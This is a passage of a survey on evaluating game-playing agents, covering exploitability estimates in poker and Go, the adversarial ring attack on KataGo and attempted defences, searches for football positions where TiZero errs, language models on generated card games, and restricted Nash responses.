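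This is possible because the folding bot never loses more than one big blind in a hand, whereas a bot that plays on can lose 200. These bots also make systematic mistakes. No-limit hold'em is too large to solve, so their programmers solved a smaller game that treats similar hands as identical, and the bots therefore play strong and slightly weaker hands the same way. LBR distinguishes every hand and can bet heavily when this grouping leads the bot into a mistake. It needed only two bet sizes, pot-sized and all-in, for most of its winnings. The bots' simplified games almost always included both, so Lisý and Bowling attribute the losses more to the grouping of cards than to unfamiliar bets.

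Folding is still not the better way to play, because the folding bot loses to practically anybody, even an opponent with no information about it. The other bots lose thousands only to an opponent that can look up their probabilities. In the 2016 competition, the top three bots beat one another by fewer than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Slumbot also beat Act1 there, although Act1 was the least exploitable of the four in these tests.

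The table also shows that the estimate depends heavily on the attack. With 56 bet sizes in all four rounds, both versions of Hyperborean look less exploitable than the folding bot, and Slumbot looks a third as exploitable as Act1. Making LBR wait for the third round reverses both conclusions. In the worst case, the estimate is useless. Lisý and Bowling also tested a bot that distinguished every hand but had learned only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and bet everything. When LBR had the same four actions, it lost 536 to this bot, although an exact calculation showed that a best response limited to these actions would win 90. Given 56 bet sizes, LBR won 2,403, because the bot had to treat each unfamiliar bet size as one it had trained on.

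### Learning a best response

LBR relies on a poker-specific rule for estimating what a hand is worth. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) replaces the rule with a neural network that learns to estimate the value of a position, so the same method works in other games. For each decision, the attacker samples a possible hidden state, such as the agent's cards, using the probabilities implied by the agent's known policy. It simulates the game from there, using the agent's policy for the agent's moves and the network to suggest its own moves and estimate who is winning. After many simulations, it chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one. The network learns from the results of complete games.

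They first checked the method where the exact answer was available. In seven small games, against policies close to equilibrium but still exploitable, the attacker found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the true NashConv. Large games were harder. Against a reconstruction of the 2016 Slumbot, the attacker won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. LBR had won less than this from the original Slumbot when it could bet in every round, but more than three times as much, 4,020, when it waited to bet. A simple attacker with one well-chosen poker rule therefore gave a much better bound than a general one trained on more than a hundred specialised chips.

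In Go, Timbers and colleagues attacked two versions of AlphaZero that had learned to evaluate positions differently. The standard version won only 23% of games against the variant, a gap of about 207 Elo points. But the attacker beat the standard version in roughly 20% of games and the stronger variant in 40%. The researchers conclude that choosing between the two by a direct match could lead someone to pick the more vulnerable one.

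But they also report a better attack, in which they trained the attacker first against a version of AlphaZero that simulated only one continuation before each move, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally the full program's 800. The attacker's win rate against the full program rose to around 90%. The earlier figures of 20% and 40% therefore reflected how hard it was to learn to beat each version more than how badly either could lose.

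The same doubt applies to a more recent comparison in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026), which studied the card game Legends of Code and Magic. The champion program, ByteRL, chooses its moves with a neural network and does not look ahead. Rubin's agents sample possible cards for the opponent and search for the best plan for the turn. Rubin trained a separate attacker against each agent. Averaged over their last five evaluations, the attackers won 90.1% of games against ByteRL, 61.9% against an agent that sampled 16 possibilities, and 69.3% against one that sampled 64.

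Rubin presents the agents as evenly matched but very different in exploitability, since one of the search agents won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL. But that agent had to guess the opponent's deck, while the agents that Rubin attacked knew it. A search agent with this knowledge won 59.6% against ByteRL, so the comparison was not quite between equals. Rubin also ran only one attack per agent. Search may well make an agent harder to exploit, but after AlphaZero's jump to 90%, a figure in the sixties from a single training method is weak evidence that no better attack exists.

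### The worst result against a fixed pool

Within-population exploitability, the agent's worst result against a pool of existing opponents, takes less compute to measure than finding a best response. It is also a lower bound on exploitability, since every member of the pool is a legal opponent. A mixture of members cannot do better against the agent than the best single member, because the mixture's expected result is a weighted average of its members' results.

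Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, use a version of this measure for StarCraft II agents that learn only from recorded games. Each agent plays seven opponents: a bot that comes with the game and six reference agents. Mathieu and colleagues call the result robustness and define it as

$$\text{robustness}(p) = 1 - \min_{q} f(p, q)$$

where *f*(*p*, *q*) is the chance that agent *p* beats opponent *q*. By this formula, a *low* score is good. Yet they describe the measure as one minus exploitability and say that the aim is to maximise it.

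The description of the score as one minus exploitability is right, but the printed formula is wrong. If an agent's minimum win rate is 30%, and there are no draws, some opponent beats it 70% of the time. Its exploitability within the pool is therefore 70%, and one minus that is 30%, but the printed formula gives 70%. The reported scores fit the description, since AlphaStar Final, by far the strongest agent tested, scores 100% and the built-in bot scores 3%. Under the printed formula, a score of 100% would mean that AlphaStar Final lost every game to at least one of the seven opponents.

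A higher score is better, but even 100% means only that an agent beat these seven opponents. The definition also puts the reference agents at a disadvantage. Each belongs to the pool and so plays against itself, which limits its score to 50%, the score the best of them gets.

*Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang, Ma and Wellman, 2022) gives an example of how badly a small pool can mislead. The payoff table is below.

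| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| Agent 2 | +0.1 | 0 | +2 |
| Agent 3 | +3 | −2 | 0 |

In a pool of agents 1 and 3, nothing beats agent 3, so its within-population exploitability is zero. Adding agent 2 raises agent 3's exploitability to 2. Agent 2 beats both of the others and is the equilibrium choice, but a researcher with only the smaller table could not have guessed this.

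Wang and colleagues consider methods that build a pool by repeatedly training a best response to some mixture of the agents so far. They compare a method that responds to the pool's equilibrium with one that responds to an even mixture. Both start with agent 1 and add agent 3, so their pools are identical. But researchers often judge each method by the exploitability of its own mixture. The equilibrium of this pool is always to play agent 3, which has an exploitability of 2 in the full game. The even mixture has an exploitability of 1.5, so the second method appears to be better.

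Wang and colleagues recommend using the same rule to select the mixture from every pool, whatever method produced the pool. The test opponents should also be the same for every agent. If each research group tests its agent against opponents from its own training run, low measured exploitability may only mean that the run never produced an opponent that could exploit the agent.

### Equally exploitable, but not equally strong

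Even when exploitability is computed exactly, it can be the same for agents of very different strength. Schmid compares a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are equally exploitable, because a best response beats them every time. The problem is worst in games that end in a plain win or loss. There, an agent that always plays the same way and has one losing line can have the maximum exploitability, because an opponent can repeat that line and win every game.

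The effort needed to find a best response can distinguish agents with similar exploitability. In Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, Timbers and colleagues compared a bot that always folds with one produced by seven rounds of an equilibrium-finding algorithm. Their exploitabilities were 1 and 1.01, but the learning curves showed that the second was harder to exploit. This difficulty depends on the attacker's learning method as well as the agent.

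For games without hidden information or chance, Ahmad, Sturtevant and Bowling (2021), in *Measuring the Solution Strength of Learning Agents in Adversarial Perfect Information Games*, propose measuring how close an agent comes to solving the game. They turn the three traditional senses of "solved" into scores:

- The ultra-weak score is how often the agent, playing against itself, reaches the result that perfect play would produce.
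- The weak score follows the agent's policy against every possible sequence of replies and gives the share that end in that result.
- The strong score covers every possible position, including those the agent would never reach, and measures how accurately it judges who should win and how often it picks a best move.

Ahmad and colleagues trained an agent in the style of AlphaZero on Chinese checkers with a 4×4 board and three pieces per side. A separate program had completely solved this game, which has 309,452 legal positions, showing that the first player wins with perfect play. By the twelfth round of training, the first player won every game the agent played against itself, as it would with perfect play. But when they followed every possible reply, the first player won only 95.5% of the lines after ten rounds of training and 98.0% after twenty. Further training did not improve on this.

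An untrained network with the same search procedure already won 88.6%. If both agents always play the same way, both have the maximum exploitability as first player, since each has at least one losing line. The weak score shows that the trained agent has far fewer losing lines than the untrained one.

The score's own weakness is that it counts foolish replies as heavily as clever ones. An untrained agent can reach 88.6% largely because most sequences of replies are bad, and the remaining 2% might include exactly the lines a good opponent would choose. Ahmad and colleagues suggest counting only the lines in which the opponent plays well might be fairer. The method also requires a complete solution of the game, which rules out chess and Go.

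### Three or more players

In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy with zero exploitability cannot lose on average if it plays both sides equally often. Schmid explains that this guarantee does not hold with more than two players, because the game no longer has a single value and policies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined.

Suppose three players each choose left or right, and anyone who chooses differently from the other two pays each of them 1 chip. If all three choose left, or all three choose right, nobody gains by switching, so the NashConv is zero. But an agent that has learned to choose left loses 2 chips every round, the most the rules allow, against two agents that have learned to choose right, even though all three learned strategies from equilibria with zero NashConv.

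In such games, NashConv still measures how much a player could gain by switching alone. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports such estimates for Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by playing against itself. In a small three-player version of the game, trained attackers won an average of about 1.0 unit per round from the version of Solly trained for 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 from later versions. Solly had become harder for this type of attacker to exploit. Even a score of zero would not have shown that it was safe against two opponents who play differently from Solly.

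### Language models

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also uses exploitability to test programs that language models write. It computes exact best responses to them by linear programming in games with hidden information. The stated reason is that an agent can do well against a fixed set of opponents by exploiting their particular mistakes, yet be easy to exploit itself.

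Estimates for language models that choose the moves themselves are harder to find, and the amount of computation required is a likely reason. LBR depends on how the bot would respond with each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards in hold'em. Lisý and Bowling estimate that a hand against LBR can take up to 1,327 times as much computation as an ordinary hand if LBR evaluates one bet size, and about 74,000 times as much if it evaluates 56. A language model that reasons before each move and returns only the move would need even more, because estimating its move probabilities requires prompting it repeatedly with the same situation.

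Timbers and colleagues suggest getting round this for any slow agent by training a fast network to imitate it and letting the attacker search against the imitation. The attacker's average winnings against the real agent are still a valid lower bound on its exploitability, however poor the imitation is.

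## Robustness to unfamiliar opponents and positions

Exploitability describes an agent's worst case under fixed rules, while robustness describes how its results change in unfamiliar conditions. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other.

A policy with zero exploitability in one game may not be robust to a change in the rules. In rock, paper, scissors, playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. Suppose the rules change so that when rock wins, the winner gains 2 points and the loser loses 2, instead of 1 each. An opponent who always plays rock now wins 2 points a third of the time and loses 1 point a third of the time, so the policy loses an average of a third of a point per round.

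Schmid describes the reverse case, a strong chess program that is as exploitable as one that always resigns because it has a single losing line. If nobody has found that line, the program may keep its win rate against unfamiliar opponents, from unusual openings and at any time limit.

A robustness score means little without a description of what changed. The change can be arbitrary, such as a new map or a human partner the agent has never played with, or it can be chosen to hurt the agent's performance. An adversarial policy is a change of the second kind. Robustness and exploitability overlap in this case, because the policy's winnings against the agent are also a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

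### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is the strongest Go program whose code is public. Like AlphaZero, it learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by simulating many continuations. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the opponent wins 97.3% of games when KataGo simulates 4,096 continuations per move. At that setting, KataGo's estimated Elo rating is more than 1,200 points above the highest any person has reached.

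The attack exploits KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups. In Go, stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a group that closes into a ring around some of the attacker's stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. A human player would capture the stones inside the ring before the attacker could capture the ring.

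*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes how the attacker learned this. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies, which requires being able to query the network but not to see inside it. It began against a version of KataGo that hardly searched and moved on to stronger settings as it improved. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU, about a tenth of what KataGo's training had needed.

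The attacker beats KataGo, which beats amateurs, yet the attacker is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it searched more, simulating ten million continuations per move. The same attack won games against several other top programs, and one of the researchers learned to carry it out by hand.

### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues studied whether this weakness could be fixed. Go looks like a favourable case for defence because the programs are extremely strong, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the weakness is simple enough to explain to a beginner. The researchers evaluated each defence by training new attackers against the defended program, which is a much harder test than replaying the old attack.

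KataGo's developer had already started on the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, began from positions containing such rings. This training worked against the original attacker. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games against it. But when the researchers trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 continuations per move.

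New attackers kept beating later versions of KataGo. One won 65% of games against the December 2023 network. Another used an entirely different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and the rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training, and by May 2024 the first attacker's win rate had dropped to 3% and the second's to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which won 75% of games against the May 2024 network.

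The second defence automated this arms race. Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker and the rest were against itself. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games when KataGo simulated 256 continuations per move. But the final attacker, which KataGo had not trained against, won 59% of games when KataGo simulated 4,096 continuations per move.

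Two other attackers, which had not trained against the intermediate versions, won 81% and 91% of games when the final KataGo simulated 512 continuations, but only 4% and 5% when it simulated 4,096. So the nine rounds gave KataGo some protection. They also made it about 107 Elo points weaker in ordinary play, so anyone choosing by rating would have picked the undefended version.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a program that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached roughly the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professionals, but it lost 78% of its games to a retrained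 attacker.

The table compares the results. The last column gives the attacker's total computation, including the training of any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the defender's.

| Defender | Attacker | Continuations per move (defender) | Attacker wins | Attacker's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Same | Original | 10,000,000 | 72% | 10% |
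| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Same | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Newer ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | Newer ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Same | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
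| Same | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer program | Retrained original | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Tseng and colleagues report in their introduction that retraining raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92% against the first defence, using 8% of the defender's compute, and to 90% against the second, using 26%. They don't say there how much KataGo was searching. The rates in the table are lower when KataGo searches a lot, although even 42% is remarkable for an attacker that plays so strangely.

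The transformer result is good evidence that convolution is not the cause, but the attack took a lot of compute. The attacker trained for 409 GPU-days on top of the 2,223 it had inherited, while the program it attacked had trained for only 563. A more telling demonstration used an 11×11 board, where the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning from a losing position. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because playing only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore such positions. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would handle them correctly.

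### KataGo and similar programs since then

*ResTNet* (2024) presents a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, and reports that this design significantly reduced the ring attack's average success rate from 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe the design as more robust but still vulnerable. KataGo released its own transformer networks in 2026. In *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the Go analysis website AI Sensei says they provide significantly stronger analysis and misread complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published a retest of the attacks on these networks, so it is unclear whether they still have the weakness.

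KataGo did lose a well-publicised match in July 2026, but for different reasons. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin lost the first game heavily but won the second by 4.5 points. He opened that game with a long standard sequence called the Flying Dagger, which filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won the third by 11.5 points by avoiding fights and holding on to territory, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

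These accounts describe sound play from a favourable start, not a ring attack. The conditions also favoured Shin, who had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not search during his turns. Three games are too few to estimate a win rate precisely, since two wins out of three are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. The match tests strength, because it shows how much of a head start the best human player needs under these conditions. An even match against KataGo would be much harder for the human, unless they knew a working attack.

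### Three ways to measure robustness

A win rate against one attacker depends on who built the attacker and how hard they tried. Tseng and colleagues propose three broader measures.

An agent is **human-robust** against a set of opponents if it avoids the mistakes a person would avoid when playing them. To test this, suppose an all-knowing observer can pause the game at any point and have a person of ordinary skill take over for some moves. The agent fails if that person would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result without hindsight. None of the defended Go programs passes, because almost any amateur would capture the stones inside the ring.

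This measure identifies failures that are embarrassing as well as damaging. It should carry over to games where people can recognise a blunder, such as chess or football. It is less useful in poker, where a person of ordinary skill might well do no better than the bots. The bots lost heavily to local best response because their probabilities were slightly wrong for many hands. The measure is also less useful in a newly invented game, because nobody has ordinary skill at it yet. It gives only a pass or a fail, so it can't show that one failing agent is better than another.

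**Training-compute robustness** is the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins at least a chosen share of games while using no more computation per move than the agent. Tseng and colleagues usually express it as a fraction of the computation used to train the agent. Nobody can try every training method, so an experiment only gives an upper limit, which each better attack lowers. For an attacker that wins half its games, the fraction is at most 1, because retraining the same program from scratch produces an equal opponent, and it is zero if the attacker can copy the agent.

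Of the three, this measure carries over to other games most easily, since it needs neither human experts nor an adjustable search. In games with scores or hidden cards, the attacker's target could be chips per hand instead of wins. But the result depends on whether the attacker's earlier training is counted. The attacker that beat KataGo's May 2024 network needed only 293 GPU-days of new training, or 0.7% of KataGo's total, because it started from an earlier attacker. Including that attacker's training raises the figure to 9%. The 9% figure is a fairer measure of KataGo's robustness, but if the earlier attackers were public, training the next one would take closer to 0.7%.

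**Inference-compute robustness** is how quickly the agent's results against an attacker improve when it gets more computation per move. The natural baseline is how quickly it improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. After the nine rounds of training, eight times as much search cut the fresh attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%, but sixteen times as much cut the win rate of the final attacker in the series only from 59% to 42%. No defended program improved as fast against the strongest attackers as it did against its own copy.

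Retesting an agent with more search distinguishes oversights, which the extra search can correct, from mistaken evaluations that persist. The test works for any agent with an adjustable search, and it could work for language models that can reason for longer before each move. It doesn't work for an agent that picks its moves in a single pass through a network. A good score with more search is also little reassurance if the agent has to move quickly.

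### Searching for positions where an agent errs

Training an attacker takes a lot of computation and reveals only weaknesses that an opponent can reach from the normal start. Evaluators can instead search directly for starting positions that the agent handles badly. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, MADRID, and tests it on TiZero, which had trained for 45 days and was the best agent at the time for an 11-a-side football simulator.

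MADRID needs other policies to show what TiZero should have done. Samvelyan and colleagues used 51 of them: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and the three bots built into the simulator. For each starting position θ and reference policy *R*, they estimated TiZero's regret, or how much better *R* does than TiZero (*T*) when each plays against TiZero:

$$\text{regret}(\theta) = V_\theta(R, T) - V_\theta(T, T)$$

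Here *V* is +1 if the first team scores, −1 if the other team does, and 0 if neither scores within 128 time steps. (A full game has 3,000.) The search has four steps:

1. Divide the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts, and fill some of them with random positions.
2. Pick a stored position and move the ball and the players slightly at random.
3. Play from the new position four times and average the regret.
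4. Store the new position if its cell is empty or if it has a higher regret than the one stored there, and repeat.

On random positions, the average regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero did at least as well as the weaker policies. After 5,000 rounds of the search, a weaker policy did better than TiZero in about 90% of the stored positions and scored against it about 70% of the time. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal, and failed to tackle opponents who walked past with the ball.

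The 90% probably overstates the problem, because the search keeps whichever positions look worst after only four games. Suppose TiZero and the reference policy each have a 30% chance of scoring from some position and never concede. Their true difference is zero, but the measured regret would be 0.5 or more in about 12% of such tests. With roughly 31 tries per cell, at least one false alarm of this size would be almost certain. A simpler search that tries fresh random positions each time benefits from the same luck, but MADRID found higher regret, so some of the regret it measured is real. Replaying the stored positions many more times would show how much.

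The own goals and offside passes are recognizable as failures without statistics. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, attributes such failures largely to overfitting, meaning the agents adapted too closely to the situations they trained on. But the search can place players anywhere on the pitch, so some of the positions may never arise in a real match.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models that learned a game from lists of moves by searching for legal moves that lead them to make an illegal one. One attacker always chooses the legal move that makes an illegal reply most likely. Another chooses the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability, which leads to unfamiliar positions without aiming for a mistake. Comparing the two separates the effect of unfamiliarity from that of a targeted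 attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) proposes a simpler check for language models that judge chess positions. The tester asks about equivalent positions and sees whether the answers agree.

### Generating new games

Language models raise a different concern, because their training data may include a lot about any well-known game. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating new two-player card games with betting. Its program randomly combines decks, hand sizes, betting rounds, auctions, chances to peek at the opponent's cards, and scoring rules. In one game, the deck has eight cards, players can peek at a card at the risk of paying a chip, a pair of jacks adds three points, and each king subtracts three.

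The program rejects games that are too long, too lopsided or full of rules that never apply. Of the 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed, and Shadarevian and colleagues picked 50 that differed from each other as much as possible. They described each game by five features, including the number of distinct situations and how much the best move depends on what happens later. Twelve language models then played 40,412 matches. The models received written rules and swapped seats under the same random conditions.

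GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 0.72 chips per game above the average model, followed by GPT-5.4 at +0.64 and two Gemini models at +0.63. The differences among these four were within the margin of error. Llama 3.3 70B came last at −2.56. The gap between first and last grew from 3.3 chips across all 50 games to 5.6 on the eight hardest, or 1.7 times as large. Part of that growth comes from the higher stakes in those games, and after adjusting for stakes, the gap was 1.35 times as large.

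Strengths estimated from the 50 games also predicted the ranking on ten new games, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.95 on six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation.

But a stable ranking doesn't establish robustness, because the models play one another and their scores would not change if unfamiliar rules made all of them equally worse. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore computed exact equilibria for 27 of the games and had ten models play against them. The five strongest broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal, which is impressive for games they had never seen. The three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal.

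Breaking even against an equilibrium policy does not show that the models are hard to exploit, because "always rock" also breaks even against the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. The strongest models almost always gave the same answer in the same situation, where an equilibrium policy would often randomise. The researchers estimate that a best response would gain only about 0.06 chips per deal against the top group, but this assumes that the models' other moves follow the equilibrium. The researchers also could not solve the hardest games.

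Shadarevian and colleagues also measured how erratically each model's strength varies between similar games. They used the five features to predict a model's strength on each game from its results on the other 49, then measured the variation that neither the prediction nor sampling noise explained. On a scale adjusted for each game's stakes, this unexplained variation was 0.35 for Llama and between 0.08 and 0.12 for the leading models of April 2026. This measure may be more useful than a model's ranking to somebody who wants to use the model in an untested game.

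### Do attacks matter if ordinary opponents never find them?

Most people who use KataGo want a strong opponent or help analysing their games. The program is excellent at both, and these users will never face a ring attack. The attacker took thousands of GPU-days to train and would lose to the members of any Go club. TiZero's worst positions may never come up in a match either. Evaluators who mark an agent down for such failures should therefore explain why.

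How much the attack lowers a program's win rate depends on how often opponents use it. Suppose a program wins 99% of ordinary games and 3% of those against the attack. If one opponent in a thousand uses it, the overall win rate drops to 98.9%. If one in ten does, it drops to 89.4%. In a tournament for money, many more opponents might use it, because they have a reason to look for the attack and can repeat it once they know it works.

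Finding an attack is also much harder than copying it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the attackers' games and then played without computer help. Using the newest ring attack, he beat KataGo's December 2023 network on his third attempt, with KataGo simulating 4,096 continuations per move. An earlier version of the attack had taken him more than 20 attempts, even though KataGo was simulating only 512 continuations per move. The two-stone trick worked for him only when KataGo did practically no search, so some attacks are still too hard for humans to copy.

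After the first attack became known, people playing Go online found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged. They did not need a trained attacker to find them, and the developer added these positions to KataGo's training as well.

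## Gaining from weak opponents without becoming exploitable

An equilibrium policy is safe in a two-player zero-sum game, but it plays the same way against every opponent, so it may win very little from those who make obvious mistakes. An agent that exploits those mistakes wins more, but it has to leave the equilibrium, which a cleverer opponent can exploit.

### The trade-off in rock-paper-scissors

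Against the contest program that plays scissors 60% of the time, always playing rock averages 0.4 a round, while the equilibrium policy averages zero. But always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and the program's author could set a trap by having it favour scissors for the first hundred rounds and then play only paper.

The agent can compromise by choosing at random between the two policies each round. If it uses "always rock" a third of the time and the equilibrium policy otherwise, it averages 0.13 a round against the program, and its exploitability is 0.33.

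Another policy wins twice as much for the same risk by playing rock two thirds of the time, scissors one third, and never paper. Against the program it averages ⅔ × 0.4 + ⅓ × 0, or 0.27 a round. The most damaging opponents, "always rock" and "always paper", each win 0.33 a round from it. It does better than the random choice because it avoids paper, the only move that loses to this program on average.

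### Restricted Nash response

In 2007, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a general way to find such policies, called restricted Nash response. It needs a model of the opponent, meaning a guess at the opponent's policy, and works as follows:

1. Choose a probability *p* that reflects how far to trust the model.
2. Change the game so that the opponent has to follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play however it likes. The agent doesn't find out which of these has happened.
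3. Compute an equilibrium of the changed game and use the agent's side of it.

If *p* is 0, this gives an ordinary equilibrium policy, and if *p* is 1, it gives a best response to the model. For the program that favours scissors, varying *p* gives only three different policies, apart from ties at the boundaries.

| Value of *p* | Restricted Nash response | Average against the program | Exploitability |
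|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.56 | One third each | 0 | 0 |
| 0.56 to 0.83 | ⅔ rock, ⅓ scissors | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Above 0.83 | Always rock | 0.40 | 1 |

When *p* is below 0.56, the opponent can play enough rock and paper in its free rounds to cancel out the extra scissors, so the agent has nothing to exploit.

The method never takes more risk than it needs to. Apart from a constant, a restricted Nash response maximises

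$$p \times (\text{winnings against the model}) - (1-p) \times (\text{exploitability})$$

Any policy that wins more against the model must also be more exploitable, because otherwise its total would exceed the maximum.

Johanson and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em. They modelled seven poker programs, typically from 5 million observed hands each, and computed two responses to each model: an approximate best response and a restricted Nash response. One program, A60, was a failed experiment that played very badly. The table gives the results of the two responses to A60, and of a near-equilibrium program, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. (The small bet is the fixed bet in the first two rounds, and folding every hand loses 750 of these units.)

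| Program | Against A60 | Average against the other seven | Average against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −472 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | +582 | +7 | +78 |
| Near-equilibrium program | +93 | +51 | +56 |

The eight opponents are the seven modelled programs and the near-equilibrium program, whose result against itself counts as zero. The best response wins a very large amount from A60 but loses to every other opponent. The restricted response wins about a quarter as much from A60, which is still six times as much as the near-equilibrium program does, and roughly breaks even against the rest.

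The other restricted responses have less impressive averages across all eight opponents. Four of the seven beat the near-equilibrium program's average of 56, but three of those by 3 units or less, which is within the margin of error. A restricted response therefore helps mainly when the agent has some idea whom it is playing. Johanson and colleagues also built a program that switched between four responses according to their results during a 1,000-hand match. When it used restricted responses, it won more than the near-equilibrium program did from two opponents it had not prepared for, but it did poorly against them when it used best responses.

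They chose *p* so that each restricted response would have an exploitability of about 100. But they computed this in a simplified game, and exploitability in the full game could be much higher, as Lisý and Bowling later found for no-limit bots.

### Learning the opponent's mistakes during play

An agent facing an unknown opponent has to model it during play, and small mistakes spread over many decisions are hard to detect. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) presents an agent for this case that starts with an equilibrium policy and counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations. The agent treats a habit as real only when the whole confidence interval for its frequency is more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency. It then computes restricted responses for several values of *p*.

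The agent computes each response's exact exploitability before using it, and rejects the response if its exploitability exceeds a fixed limit. A wrong model of the opponent can therefore reduce the agent's winnings, but it can't make the agent more exploitable than that limit.

Li and Huang tested this on 24 scripted opponents in Leduc poker. Once play had settled, their agent gained 6.2 times as much as one that waits for strong evidence and then switches to a full response. The waiting agent never switched against the 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and widespread. Li and Huang also tried choosing at random between the equilibrium policy and a best response, using the same model and the same *p*. The random choice had an exploitability of 2.04, compared with 0.15 for their method.

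The trade-off can be very favourable. Against one opponent that made widespread mistakes, a restricted response with *p* at 0.5 won 46% as much as a best response and was only 6% as exploitable. But the safety check requires an exact best response, which limits the method to small games. In short matches of a larger version of Leduc, the agent often had too little evidence to act on.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent trained to exploit weak play. The paper reports the agent's winnings as a share of what a best response would win from the same opponent. This measure is useful because even a skilled agent can win little from a cautious opponent. To check safety, the paper also tests the agent against an equilibrium policy in two miniature poker games, where the agent loses slightly. This check is much weaker than computing exploitability.

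### A benchmark for both abilities

Lanctot and colleagues built a benchmark that measures both winnings against weak opponents and losses to strong ones. Each match is 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and a player's score is rounds won minus rounds lost. The opponents are 43 bots from two programming contests that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Contestants wrote 25 of them, and the other 18 are mostly simple programs, some of them weak on purpose. Each bot can see all previous rounds of the match but not who its opponent is.

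One of the simple bots always plays rock, another follows the digits of pi, and a third plays whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. Iocainebot, which won the first contest, predicts the opponent's next move in several ways. From each prediction it derives six replies, including replies to an opponent that has predicted its move. It then uses whichever combination of prediction method and reply would have worked best so far. Greenberg, which won the second contest, extends this approach with better predictions.

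If *u*(π, *b*) is the average score of agent π against bot *b* over many matches, the three measures are

$$\text{return}(\pi) = \frac{1}{43}\sum_b u(\pi, b)$$

$$\text{within-population exploitability}(\pi) = \max_b \big[-u(\pi, b)\big]$$

$$\text{combined score}(\pi) = \text{return}(\pi) - \text{within-population exploitability}(\pi)$$

| Player | Combined score | Population return | Within-population exploitability |
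|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 284.50 | 288.15 | 3.65 |
| Iocainebot | 250.00 | 255.00 | 5.00 |
| Biopic | 159.70 | 196.36 | 36.66 |
| Phasenbott | 120.54 | 232.25 | 111.71 |
| Uniform player | −9.31 | 0.00 | 9.31 |

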